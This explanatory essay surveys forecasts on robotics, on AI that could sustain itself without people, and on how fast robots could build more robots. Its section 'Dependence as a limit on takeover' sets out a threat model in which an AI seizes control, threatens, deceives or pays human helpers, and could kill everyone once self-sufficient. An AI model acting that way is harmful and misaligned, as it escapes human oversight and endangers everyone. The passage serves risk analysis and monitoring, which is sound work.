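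Candelon and Asséo (2026), in *The jagged frontier gets a body*, expect progress to be uneven, with robots moving from factories to warehouses, then to public places such as shops and hospitals, and finally to homes. Cleaning and inspection robots are already in wide use. The paper estimates that robots will handle objects on assembly lines within three years, restock shelves and serve customers within five, and provide general help at home in 10 to 15. Candelon is a partner in a private equity firm, and Asséo invests in robotics and helps to sell AGIBOT's robots in Europe, so they aren't disinterested either. However, predicting that general help at home is at least a decade away does little to help sell robots.

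The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. A robot that does everyday tasks 85% of the time might well count as Yao's breakthrough, but it would still fail too often for most homes. Holson notes that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, yet he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024. He now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15.

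AGIBOT's record shows how much work it takes to make robots reliable. In June its robots completed more than 64,000 factory tasks on a livestream with a 99.99% success rate, or about six failures. To reach that rate, staff had worked eight-hour sessions in the middle of the night for a month.

### Steps or a jump

So far, robots have gained useful physical abilities in steps. They first succeeded commercially in navigation and warehouse picking, and they are still most reliable when doing a narrow task in a familiar place. They have also improved in unfamiliar homes, but they score 56% on three chores and are still far from providing general help.

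The best evidence that a jump is possible comes from Apple's experiments. With the same software, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) succeeded on 35% of 120 simulated tasks, and Opus 5.5 (September 2026) succeeded on 83%. Nobody had to teach the newer model the tasks one at a time. If such controllers become fast enough, each improvement in general AI could make robots better at many jobs at once. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the tasks involved only one arm with a simple gripper. Better control also won't remove hardware limits such as battery life and the quality of a robot's fingers.

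Some apparent jumps in robots' ability come from how chores are scored. Suppose a chore means putting away 14 toys, and the robot has the same chance of success with each one. At 84% per toy, it finishes the whole chore about 9% of the time, and at 96%, about 56% of the time. Those are Figure's scores without and with the initial training, although its test also included beds and towels. A modest improvement in each movement can therefore look like a breakthrough when only finished chores are counted. High reliability is also slow to reach, because finishing the chore 99% of the time would allow only one failure in about 1,400 toys.

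Holson has since published harder challenges, such as helping a person carry a coffee table through a door, or getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. Entrants can train for each task and submit their best uncut video, so a win would show that a robot can do the task at least once, but not that it can do it reliably or do other tasks.

To detect a jump, an independent tester would need a long, fixed list of varied tasks that the developers had never seen. Every few months, robots would attempt each task many times in unfamiliar buildings, with a time limit and no human help. For each task, the tester would publish both complete successes and partial credit. If robots are gaining ability one task at a time, success rates on the tasks will pass 90% on scattered dates over many years. In a jump, most of the rates would pass 90% within a few months of each other, and the new training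 data needed for each task would fall close to zero.

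## AI that could survive without people

A robot that could do any job in a house would still need people to make its spare parts and keep the power on. According to the independence version of the claim about embodiment, AI would become different in kind once machines did that work too.

### Two definitions

In a post on X, as published by Coinlive, Vitalik Buterin proposed defining AGI as AI powerful enough to continue civilisation by itself if everyone suddenly disappeared and it had a robot body. OpenAI's definition compares AI with people at paid work, but Buterin's scenario leaves no people to compare it with. He conceded that his definition would be very hard to measure. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, he chose it anyway because it captures the difference many people sense between "the AI we are used to", which is a tool that constantly relies on people, and AGI, which would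 be a self-sufficient life form.

Buterin treats superintelligence as a separate matter. He thinks AI will reach it when human involvement no longer adds anything to the result, as has happened in chess. Both prospects frighten him because people might lose control, and he would rather developers build tools that make people more intelligent.

"Life form" is a slightly odd term for something independent, because living things can depend on other living things. A tapeworm dies without a host, and people would starve without plants. Buterin's AGI would no longer need people, but it would still need sunlight or fuel, ores, and its own machines.

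Ajeya Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI, published in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, is more demanding. It covers a population of AI systems together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them. The population is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died.

Buterin's definition is about ability, and his thought experiment assumes that the AI has robot bodies. Cotra's definition also requires that somebody has built the machines and put AI in charge of them. Suppose a company finishes a model in March that could run every mine, chip factory and power station on Earth, given enough robots, but the world has only 50,000 robots. The model meets Buterin's definition but not Cotra's, because too few robots have been built. If people vanished in April, the model would probably stop working once the electricity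 failed.

Cotra thinks it is an advantage that her definition depends on deployment. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to race to automate themselves as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. This is more plausible for chip designers than for power companies and mines, which are more heavily regulated and less eager to adopt new technology. Cotra answers that AI companies could take over slow parts of the supply chain themselves.

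She also wanted a milestone that people couldn't water down. She told 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast about global problems, about a panel in New York where seven or eight of the ten panellists agreed that AGI would probably arrive by 2030. The moderator had defined AGI as AI that can do everything humans can do, yet eight of the panellists also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra asked some of them about this, they said we more or less have AGI already. It would be much harder to claim that we already have AI that could survive without people.

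### What survival would take

Electricity would be the most urgent problem. Power stations need fuel and repairs, storms bring down cables, and cooling systems break. Planned Obsolescence compares this upkeep to a living body constantly repairing itself. If its hardware were similar to today's, AI would have to direct swarms of robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house its chips.

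The chips also wear out. If they last six years on average, AI has to replace about a sixth of them every year just to keep its population the same size. To do this, robots would have to take over all the work from mining very pure quartz to running the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon wafers. The lithography machines, robots, trucks and mining equipment wear out too, so AI would also need factories for all of those and for their parts.

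Cotra's definition also requires growth. At first, AI could make more copies of itself without more hardware, for example by training smaller models to do the same work. After that, it would need more mines, factories and power stations. Later, it would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from its own industry, and protect itself from geomagnetic storms, which are caused by the sun and can damage power grids. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science far beyond what people know. The hardware might end up as microscopic machines that, like bacteria, copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

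Cotra's definition requires much more than survival in the ordinary sense. AI that could run the industry of 2035 for a century after people were gone, but never invent anything, would fail it because the AI would eventually exhaust some material it couldn't replace.

### Six milestones

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) places bare self-sufficiency on a longer scale of automation. She measures how automated an industry is by how much its output would fall if people stopped working in it, and names three stages.

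- **Adequacy:** machines can produce something without people, however little. Farming isn't there yet. Giving up farm machinery would probably cut yields by well over 90%, but taking away the people would cut them by 100%, because the tractors would just sit there.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people. An AI company that could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25% would be somewhat past this point.
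- **Supremacy:** output would go up if people left. In chess, a computer playing alone wins more games for the money than a computer with a human partner, who can at best agree with all its moves.

The farming example shows that machines can be indispensable and still useless alone. It also shows why parity has to come after adequacy. Losing the AI can't reduce output by more than 100%, so losing people can matter less than losing the AI only if the machines can already produce something by themselves.

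Cotra applies the three stages to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, chip factories, the companies that equip them, and power stations. This gives six milestones, each illustrated in the table.

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI agents make slow progress after all the researchers leave | Robots turn out a few chips after all the workers leave |
| Parity | A company would rather lose its researchers than its AI | The supply chain would rather lose its workers than its AI and robots |
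| Supremacy | Human researchers only slow the company down | Human workers only get in the way, from the mine to the data centre |

In April 2026 Cotra thought research adequacy was very close, and said she wouldn't be totally shocked if it had already happened. It would be easy to miss, because no company would hand over its research to AI that could barely do it. She expected research parity a couple of years after adequacy, and supremacy within another year, since by then millions of AIs would be doing AI research instead of thousands of people.

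The production milestones come later. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects the AI produced by this research to learn physical skills from far less data than current systems need. Automating production would then "mainly be a matter of rolling out AI to enough places" and making enough machinery for it to control. By the time AI reached production supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI could easily take over the world if it tried.

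Production adequacy is a weaker condition than self-sufficiency. If a hundred chips wear out each day and robots working without people can make only ten, production is adequate by Cotra's definition, but the AI population is still dying out. To be self-sufficient, AI has to make chips, robots and everything else it needs at least as fast as it loses them.

The research milestones now look closer than they did in April. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an investigation of Anthropic by METR. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation. METR found that Anthropic's AI had improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Cotra estimates that AI must be speeding up the researchers' own work about tenfold to have this effect, because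 progress also depends on computing power, which AI hasn't sped up. The public can't check much of this because the published report leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by moving their forecasts earlier. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. This is close to Cotra's research parity, which in April she expected to take up to about four years.

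### The debate between Cotra and Lee

Faster research doesn't by itself build the robots needed to replace people in mines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about how long such physical work will take. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

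Lee's first reason is that he thinks current humanoids are nowhere near matching the human hand. Cotra suspects that robots are held back more by their AI than by their hardware, as she thinks self-driving cars were. At Apple, a better AI model did far more with the same simple gripper, which supports her view. She also asks whether engineers really don't know how to build a great hand, or whether they could do it for $100 million and nobody has had a good enough reason to pay. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, though somebody might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs.

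Lee has a better argument about repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and break down after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out every week, few businesses will want the robot. Cotra doesn't really answer this, though she suggests that AI might skip steel and plastic and develop something more like biology. Lee thinks that could take decades.

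But frequent breakdowns wouldn't necessarily rule out self-sufficiency. If a robot works for 140 hours before it breaks, and other robots need 14 hours to fix it, including the time to make the parts, repairs take up a tenth of all the work robots do. That is a large but sustainable share. If a repair takes 140 hours, the robots can do nothing except repair each other. Self-sufficiency therefore depends on how much work a robot does between breakdowns compared with the work needed to fix it, and Lee's figure of one breakdown a week doesn't include the repair work.

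Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to a hundred million or a billion affordable robots. He learned to be cautious from Starship, a company whose small robots deliver lunch along pavements. Six years ago he thought the robots were about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but they still aren't, possibly because they need human maintenance and the profits are thin. Cotra replies that factories already make thousands of humanoids a year, perhaps ten thousand, and that if good ones were doubling in number every year, we should extrapolate the trend, as we do for solar panels. Lee agrees that growth becomes fairly predictable once it has started, but he doesn't think today's humanoids are good enough to count as the start.

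Starship may be a poor guide to how quickly a general-purpose robot would spread, because few people badly need a delivery robot, while billions do physical work. Denain and Rivière (2026) say in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that a robot able to replace a worker at a fraction of the cost would face almost unlimited demand. Investors would therefore probably pay for the factories, though these would still take time to build.

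Lee's last reason is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people have never written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings keep a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because it is profitable to automate, and that AI will get better at working out unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and trial and error.

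Lee and Cotra disagree about how profitable it would be to fully automate chip factories. Lee points out that the factories have probably already automated most routine tasks, and that replacing the remaining staff might save wages without making chips any faster. Cotra thinks the gain would come from opening more factories, since the chipmaker TSMC can't keep up with demand for AI chips. Clara Collier, who moderated, added that American chip factories struggle to find people with the right training.

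Lee's thought experiment is a serious problem for AI that meets only Buterin's definition, because that AI would inherit factories it had never run. The problem is much smaller under Cotra's definition, which counts AI as self-sufficient only after it has taken over the work in those factories. By then it would have learned the settings, though having to learn this tacit knowledge could delay self-sufficiency.

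Collier also asked where the supply chain for AI ends, since a chip factory relies on mines, shipping and thousands of obscure suppliers that nobody has much incentive to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do this work. Language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time because their training was broad. If robots learn physical work in the same way, nobody will have to automate each supplier separately.

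### How many people AI would still need

Cotra and Lee also disagree about the final stage before AI becomes self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, though nobody has counted them. She can imagine a stage at which millions of robots do most of the work and AI directs a few thousand people, equipped with cameras and earpieces, to do the rest. These people wouldn't need special expertise.

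Lee agrees that AI could direct workers like this a decade or more before robots could replace them, if people were willing to put up with it. But he thinks a few thousand workers would be far too few, because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine. Other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under buildings to connect cables. He expects companies to keep using specialised robots for 95% to 99% of a job and to hire a person for the rest, since that is cheaper than a robot that can do everything.

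If AI needs 30 million workers now and robots take over 99% of their work, it will still need 300,000. To get down to 3,000, robots have to take over 99.99%. Lee says that Waymo's software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that it proved very hard to predict how long the rest would take.

The two would also look for different evidence. Lee would watch how many humanoids there are, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. If robots improve quickly but few of them are humanoids, he would see this as a sign that people are still essential. Cotra would count any kind of automation, and wants someone to map the whole supply chain and record which jobs people do and which jobs machines do. Researchers could then estimate every year how many people AI needs.

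Both forecasters are extrapolating from the technology they know best. Cotra's recent mistakes have been about software, where progress was faster than she predicted. In January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year, the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human engineer 24 hours. Cotra (2026) acknowledges in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimated length of tasks AI could manage had already risen from about five hours to about twelve by early March, although the measurement was very uncertain. Lee's experience is with delivery robots and driverless cars, which took longer than he expected. That experience is more relevant to a question about mines and power lines, but none of those projects had AI systems that could do research and help solve the engineering problems.

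The AI researcher Ege Erdil falls between them. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median date for full automation as 2040 and reports that he expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed as early as 2027. Full automation isn't quite the same as self-sufficiency, but his forecasts suggest that someone can expect rapid progress with simple chores and still think the rest will take more than a decade.

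### Dependence as a limit on takeover

If AI killed everyone while people still ran the power stations, it would soon shut down. An AI that wanted to achieve anything afterwards would therefore have a good reason to keep people alive until it could manage without them. Cotra chose self-sufficiency as a milestone partly because AI would have to reach it before it could wipe out humanity without destroying itself.

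This argument relies on the AI understanding its own situation and needing to keep running. An AI that overestimated its robots might attack too early, and one whose goal was complete as soon as it acted would not need to keep running. More importantly, the argument applies much less to an AI taking control than to one killing everyone.

AI might take over while still depending on people to mine, drive and repair things, just as human rulers have always depended on the people they controlled. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned in November 2026 of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Robots won't be able to run the world's industry by then, so people would still do almost all of the physical work.

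Those people would have some bargaining power, because they could in theory stop the AI by refusing to work. But they would have to do it together, since an AI that needs millions of workers may not need any particular one of them, and each would still have to earn a living. An AI in control of the money, the communications and the police could make a general strike very difficult to organise.

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI better than any expert at computer-based work could use human labour to build robots for itself, and might no longer need that labour within a year or two. She expects AI to try this whether or not it has taken over, because people in control of it would also want to automate physical work. AI could therefore take over before it was self-sufficient, while it still relied on people to build the robots that would replace them.

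An AI's need for human workers also becomes a weaker barrier to killing everyone else well before the number of essential workers reaches zero. It couldn't secretly recruit tens of millions of people, but it might find a few hundred it could threaten, deceive or pay, and some might help willingly. Cotra and Lee discuss the difference between thousands and millions at length for this reason. A few hundred helpers could live for a long time on the supplies in the world's warehouses. But they would also need medical care and would eventually grow old, so the AI would have to keep part of the human economy going or automate the remaining jobs while they were alive.

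AI might also become self-sufficient with hardly any robots. In the debate, Cotra describes superintelligent AI in a data centre directing people and robots in biology laboratories until they produce tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. She finds it hard to put a very low probability on this. Lee doesn't rule it out, but he thinks inventing radically new technology would take longer than she expects. The AI would still depend on people during the laboratory work, so the limit would hold until then, but anyone tracking the number of humanoid robots would get no warning that it was about to end.

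For these reasons Cotra doesn't think we should wait for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions. She suggests watching for AI that tries to become less dependent on people, because even a takeover attempt made far too early to succeed would probably include such efforts.

### Whether there is a threshold at all

If the number of people AI needs falls gradually from tens of millions to none, it isn't obvious that anything special happens at the end. The economy would hardly change when the last essential worker became replaceable, and that worker might keep the job for years.

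Narayanan doubts that automation will get that far by default. He expects that even after AI can do every well-defined task in most office jobs, people will still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between the tasks, so he expects no discontinuity. His argument is about cognitive work, but Lee makes much the same point about the person who carries parts to a robot.

There is still a real threshold, but only when we ask whether AI could survive without people. Even if most of what it needs to do so develops gradually, AI will depend on people until the last missing part is in place.

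The threshold probably comes before AI can do every job it needs done, because the system would keep running for a while after people disappeared. Suppose only people can make a certain bearing, and the warehouses hold enough for ten years. AI that could learn to make the bearing in two years would survive, but not if the warehouses held only one year's supply. So AI becomes able to survive when it can learn each missing job before the supplies from that job run out. Both its speed of learning and the size of its stocks could change suddenly. A new model might shorten the learning time from decades to months, and the AI could cross the threshold without any increase in the number of robots.

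How fast AI learns also affects how well people could protect themselves by staying essential. Narayanan welcomes the human bottleneck because it gives people enough chances to check what AI is doing, and he would rather base regulation on whether a loop is fully closed than on measures such as computing power. Governments could extend the idea to physical work by reserving certain jobs in power stations or chip factories for people. This would protect people well if AI needed decades to learn those jobs, but hardly at all if it could learn them in a week.

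## How fast robots could build more robots

The growth version of the claim about embodiment concerns machines that build more machines than they lose, without human labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) calls this process the industrial explosion, and tentatively estimates that the number of robots might double about once a year at first.

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann described how a machine could build a copy of itself. Such a machine seems to need a complete plan of itself, which would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on. Von Neumann's design had a constructor that builds any machine from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, a controller that runs the other two in turn, and a description of these three devices. The constructor follows the description to build a new set of the three devices. The copier then duplicates the description without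 following it, and the controller puts the duplicate into the new machine, so the description never has to describe itself. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, as instructions and as something to copy, although biologists didn't know that at the time.

Von Neumann's machine took its parts from a ready supply, whereas an industry has to make the parts too. His growth model from the 1930s calculates how fast a set of industries can expand using only what they produce. *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* explains that each process uses and produces goods in fixed proportions, and that the solution is the highest constant growth rate at which no good runs short.

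Suppose an economy makes only robots and steel. Making a robot uses up 0.3 of a robot and 0.4 tonnes of steel, and making a tonne of steel uses up 0.1 of a robot and 0.3 tonnes of steel. With 50 robots and 100 tonnes of steel, the economy can make 100 robots and 200 tonnes of steel, so both double. No other mix can sustain faster growth. An economy that started with plenty of robots and little steel would have to concentrate on steel first. *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) notes that if production were so wasteful that the best growth factor was below 1, the economy would shrink whatever it did.

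### Why a manufactured workforce changes the rule

Real economies don't grow like this, because nobody can manufacture workers. In theory, doubling every input should double output because, as Asterisk's *The Great Inflection* puts it, you could set up an identical copy of every existing process. Machines and buildings can multiply along with the economy, and Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* argues that labour is probably the only key input that can't.

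A common textbook formula shows what happens when the machines multiply and the workforce doesn't:

output ∝ K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here K is capital and L is labour. Doubling K alone raises output by only 26%. Doubling output takes eight times as much capital, all of which wears out over time. Eventually the economy saves just enough to replace its worn-out capital, and growth then has to come from better technology or more people.

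If robots do all the work, labour is another kind of machine. Doubling the machines doubles output, which is enough to build new machines twice as fast, so the doubling time stays constant. *Even if workers could live on air* (Vienneau, 2014) describes this economy as the special case in which wages are zero. This change in how the economy grows makes full automation a real threshold, but we can't tell from this whether the doubling time would be one year or fifty.

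### From directed workers to very small machines

Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start after AI has taken over cognitive work, and to go through three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch each task and advise them as they worked. Forethought estimates the rise in physical output by multiplying three rough gains: a factor of 2 from better workers, 3 from better-run firms, and 2 from office workers switching to manual jobs. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

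This is probably too high. Twice as many manual workers won't produce twice as much with the same machines unless they can work extra shifts. The estimated gain from better-run firms also looks too high. *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, part of a series discussed below, says a factory at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from its inputs than an average one. It attributes only a third of the spread between factories to things AI could supply, such as better management and research.

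In the second stage, robots replace the workers. The system that copies itself would probably be a set of factories rather than a single robot. The factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together they could reproduce the whole set. Many of the first robots may be humanoid because existing equipment suits human workers, but factories designed for machines would eventually work better.

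The third stage relies on very small machines, because small things generally reproduce faster. Fruit flies can double in number in days, and rats in about six weeks. An engineer commenting on *The AI industrial explosion part 3* estimated that a machine shop shrunk to a fifth of its size could double in about five weeks, though some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, wouldn't speed up in proportion. The animals show that fast reproduction is physically possible, but nobody has designed machines that reproduce this quickly and can also make everything in a modern economy, including computer chips.

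### Two estimates of about a year

Forethought estimates the initial doubling time of the second stage in two ways. Both assume today's machines and plentiful AI to control them.

The first calculation compares the value of a factory's equipment with the value it produces. In 2022, American manufacturers held about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added about $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. If all of that added value were new capital, matching the existing stock would take 5.4/2.6, or about two years. Forethought shortens this to a year or less, mainly because AI might make factories two to four times as productive. It thinks the savings from running factories day and night would outweigh the labour costs that the calculation ignores.

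This is a useful check on the order of magnitude, but manufacturers depend on mines, power stations and roads that the $5.4 trillion leaves out. Factories that also had to reproduce those would take longer.

The second estimate asks how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot does three times as much by working day and night, and twice as much again because AI directs it as well as the best workers. Its work is therefore worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, the payback time is

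$100,000 / $240,000 per year ≈ 0.42 years, or five months.

(Forethought's summary table prints the formulas for both estimates upside down, but the worked figures are right.)

The five-month estimate is too short because a robot's price today covers only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. If that cost is normally spread over ten years of production, but the number of robots has to double in one, each robot's share is about ten times larger. Building factories in weeks instead of a year or two would also be very expensive, and may not be possible. Correcting for these problems raises the estimate to between one and two years. Forethought then lowers it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the expensive human thinking that goes into making robots.

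Another problem with the payback method is that it values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall once millions of robots were competing for the same jobs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation with a return of $250,000 a year, and points out that such profits would attract outside investors. The number of robots could then grow faster than the robots' own earnings would allow, until the market was saturated. Payback time is therefore a better measure of how eagerly people would invest than of how fast machines can physically reproduce.

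Forethought gives the result as "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix. The longer figure seems safer while the factories are still being built.

### A calculation from 402 industries

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) avoids some of these problems by including the whole supply chain. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. They record what every industry buys from every other. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

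The calculation has four steps:

1. For each industry, find how much it uses up of everything else to produce a dollar of output, including replacements for worn-out equipment.
2. Find how much extra equipment and building it needs to produce another dollar of output each year.
3. Take out the human workers and put in the robots, computing and electricity that would replace them.
4. Find the mix of industries that grows fastest when all output goes into building more capacity.

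The last step applies von Neumann's model to 402 goods instead of two. Binder finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

Robots are a surprisingly small part of this economy. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder's more technical version, assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and can replace about four full-time workers. If factories keep their current hours, the economy doubles in about 15 months. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, doubling takes just over two years. Binder's article says a tenfold rise wouldn't make a significant difference. That understates the effect, but growth would still be far faster than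 any in history.

The fastest-growing economy would consist largely of machinery, metals and construction. Today's economy has the wrong mix, like the imaginary one with too little steel. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* estimates that energy production would take about four years to double the first time and about two years the second. Because growth compounds, the size of the initial investment has a limited effect on how soon the economy doubles. In a simplified model, an economy that puts 13% of its output into the automated sector doubles in about five years, and one that puts in 0.1% doubles in about twelve.

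Binder thinks known technology could do better than the methods of 2017, which suit expensive workers and cheap machines. A steel mill from 1947 might need fifty workers where a modern one needs five, but it uses less equipment per tonne of steel. If robots are cheap, the old mill is the better design. Choosing production methods this way reduces the doubling time to between four and eight months.

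At that speed, construction delays matter much more. Suppose existing machines can produce new machines worth a times their own value each year, but the new ones take τ years to install. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

If a is 1 and there is no delay, the machines double in about 8 months. With a six-month delay, they take almost 12. Making the machines twice as productive would halve the doubling time if there were no delay, but with the delay it would fall only to about 7 months. So shortening the delay becomes more valuable as the machines become more productive.

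All of this depends on the third step. Vasco Grilo, introducing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, wrote that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but that we can learn "very little about its likelihood" from it. This is fair, because Binder shows that factories and raw materials wouldn't keep growth slow if machines could do all the work, but input-output tables can't be used to determine whether machines will be able to.

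### Resources, chips and regulation

Mining is only about 1% of American output, so Binder finds that even a large rise in its cost would slow growth only slightly. Copper is one of the harder materials to supply. The average copper content of ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, and in an economy ten times as large, mining a tonne of copper might need about three times as much equipment. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, though the parts would be bulkier.

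Oil would run short sooner, because building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the reserves. An economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double.

These answers hold for the first few doublings, but energy later sets a much firmer limit. People now use roughly 20 trillion watts, about a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth. If energy use doubled every year, it would equal all of that sunlight after about thirteen years.

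Computer chips might limit growth much earlier. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* suspected that advanced chip production would be the main bottleneck, because it is very complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that such an economy could make up for long delays by starting more factories. But he conceded that his data might hide the problem by grouping chip production with a larger industry. An average across all electronics factories can't show whether there is a three-year wait for one essential machine.

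Another commenter asked who would buy everything. If people stay in control, production should grow only as fast as they want more things. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. Beyond that, he expects competition to keep investment high. If two equal countries could each grow at his maximum rate, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

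Binder accepts that regulation would slow the robots down, but he again points to competition. He argues that a country that banned them would fall behind one that didn't, and that "someone would say yes". The calculation with 0.1% of output supports him, since a small start would delay the growth by only a few years. However, it assumes that the automated sector can buy whatever it needs from everyone else. A small country that allowed robots would still have to import chips and machine tools, and the few countries that make the most advanced ones could refuse to sell. An agreement among those countries would be much easier to enforce than he suggests.

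### The weak-links objection

Many economists expect much slower growth because they think the hardest tasks to automate will hold everything else back. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) calls these tasks "weak links". A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute.

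Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, amounting to half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The figure matches the family of averages that Fourati used for AGI scores, with p = −4. If a share s of inputs becomes unlimited and the rest stay as they are, output is multiplied by

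(1 − s)^(−1/4)

| Share of inputs that becomes unlimited | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2%, about the share spent on software | 1.005 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times |
| 99% | 3.2 times |
| 99.99% | 10 times |
| 100% | No limit within the formula |

On these assumptions, almost all the gain comes at the very end of automation. This is a good reason to doubt that automating office work alone would transform the economy, but it also makes full automation look more like a threshold.

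Binder replies that the remaining inputs wouldn't stay fixed. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. That works for jobs people can learn quickly, such as laying cables, but not for those that take ten years of training, and it wouldn't relieve a shortage of land. Twentyfold growth is only a little over four doublings. Binder expects AI to have taken over the last tasks by then, but this is a guess.

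Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, let workers move between tasks and still get slow growth. They extrapolate the spread of automation from American data going back to 1950. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry did, income becomes infinite in their equations, but only when the last weak links disappear, in about 2060. An earlier draft also considered the case where machines never learn a few tasks. In that case, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

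The data on automation are also weak. Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks machines had taken over by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that their model spreads new ideas across all tasks, although companies would have strong reasons to concentrate on the bottlenecks. The model also has no digital workers whose number could grow with investment. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor thinks that nearly all the disagreement is about when robots will match people at general physical work. Bayesian Investor expects this around 2030, while Jones's figures imply the 2040s or later.

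The best household robots still fail almost half the time at three chores, so 2030 looks early. But for most of the period that Jones and Tonetti studied, engineers had to automate one task at a time. If a single AI model can learn thousands of jobs, automation will happen faster than they extrapolated.

Theory alone doesn't settle whether growth would run away. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models in which hard-to-improve sectors keep growth bounded, and one by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can run away despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), growth runs away even though machines and workers need each other at any given moment, because the range of tasks machines can do keeps widening. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that the total income of people doing the last human tasks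 needn't vanish as automation approaches 100%, if machines make their work productive enough.

The two sides also measure different things. Binder counts physical output, such as steel, electricity and machines, and deliberately doesn't convert it into GDP. If factories made a hundred times as many goods, the goods would become very cheap, and people might spend most of their money on services such as nursing and teaching. GDP could then grow slowly while industrial output doubled every year. The economists' measure, GDP, is often better for judging living standards, and Binder's for judging how many weapons, robots or power stations a country could build.

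### Starting from 16,000 humanoids

A fast doubling time doesn't help much at first if there are hardly any robots to double. Writing for Epoch AI in April 2026, Denain and Rivière estimated that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They don't trust that trend, because production is still tiny and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Sales of robotic arms, an established industrial product, were about 570,000 in 2025 and were taking eight years to double.

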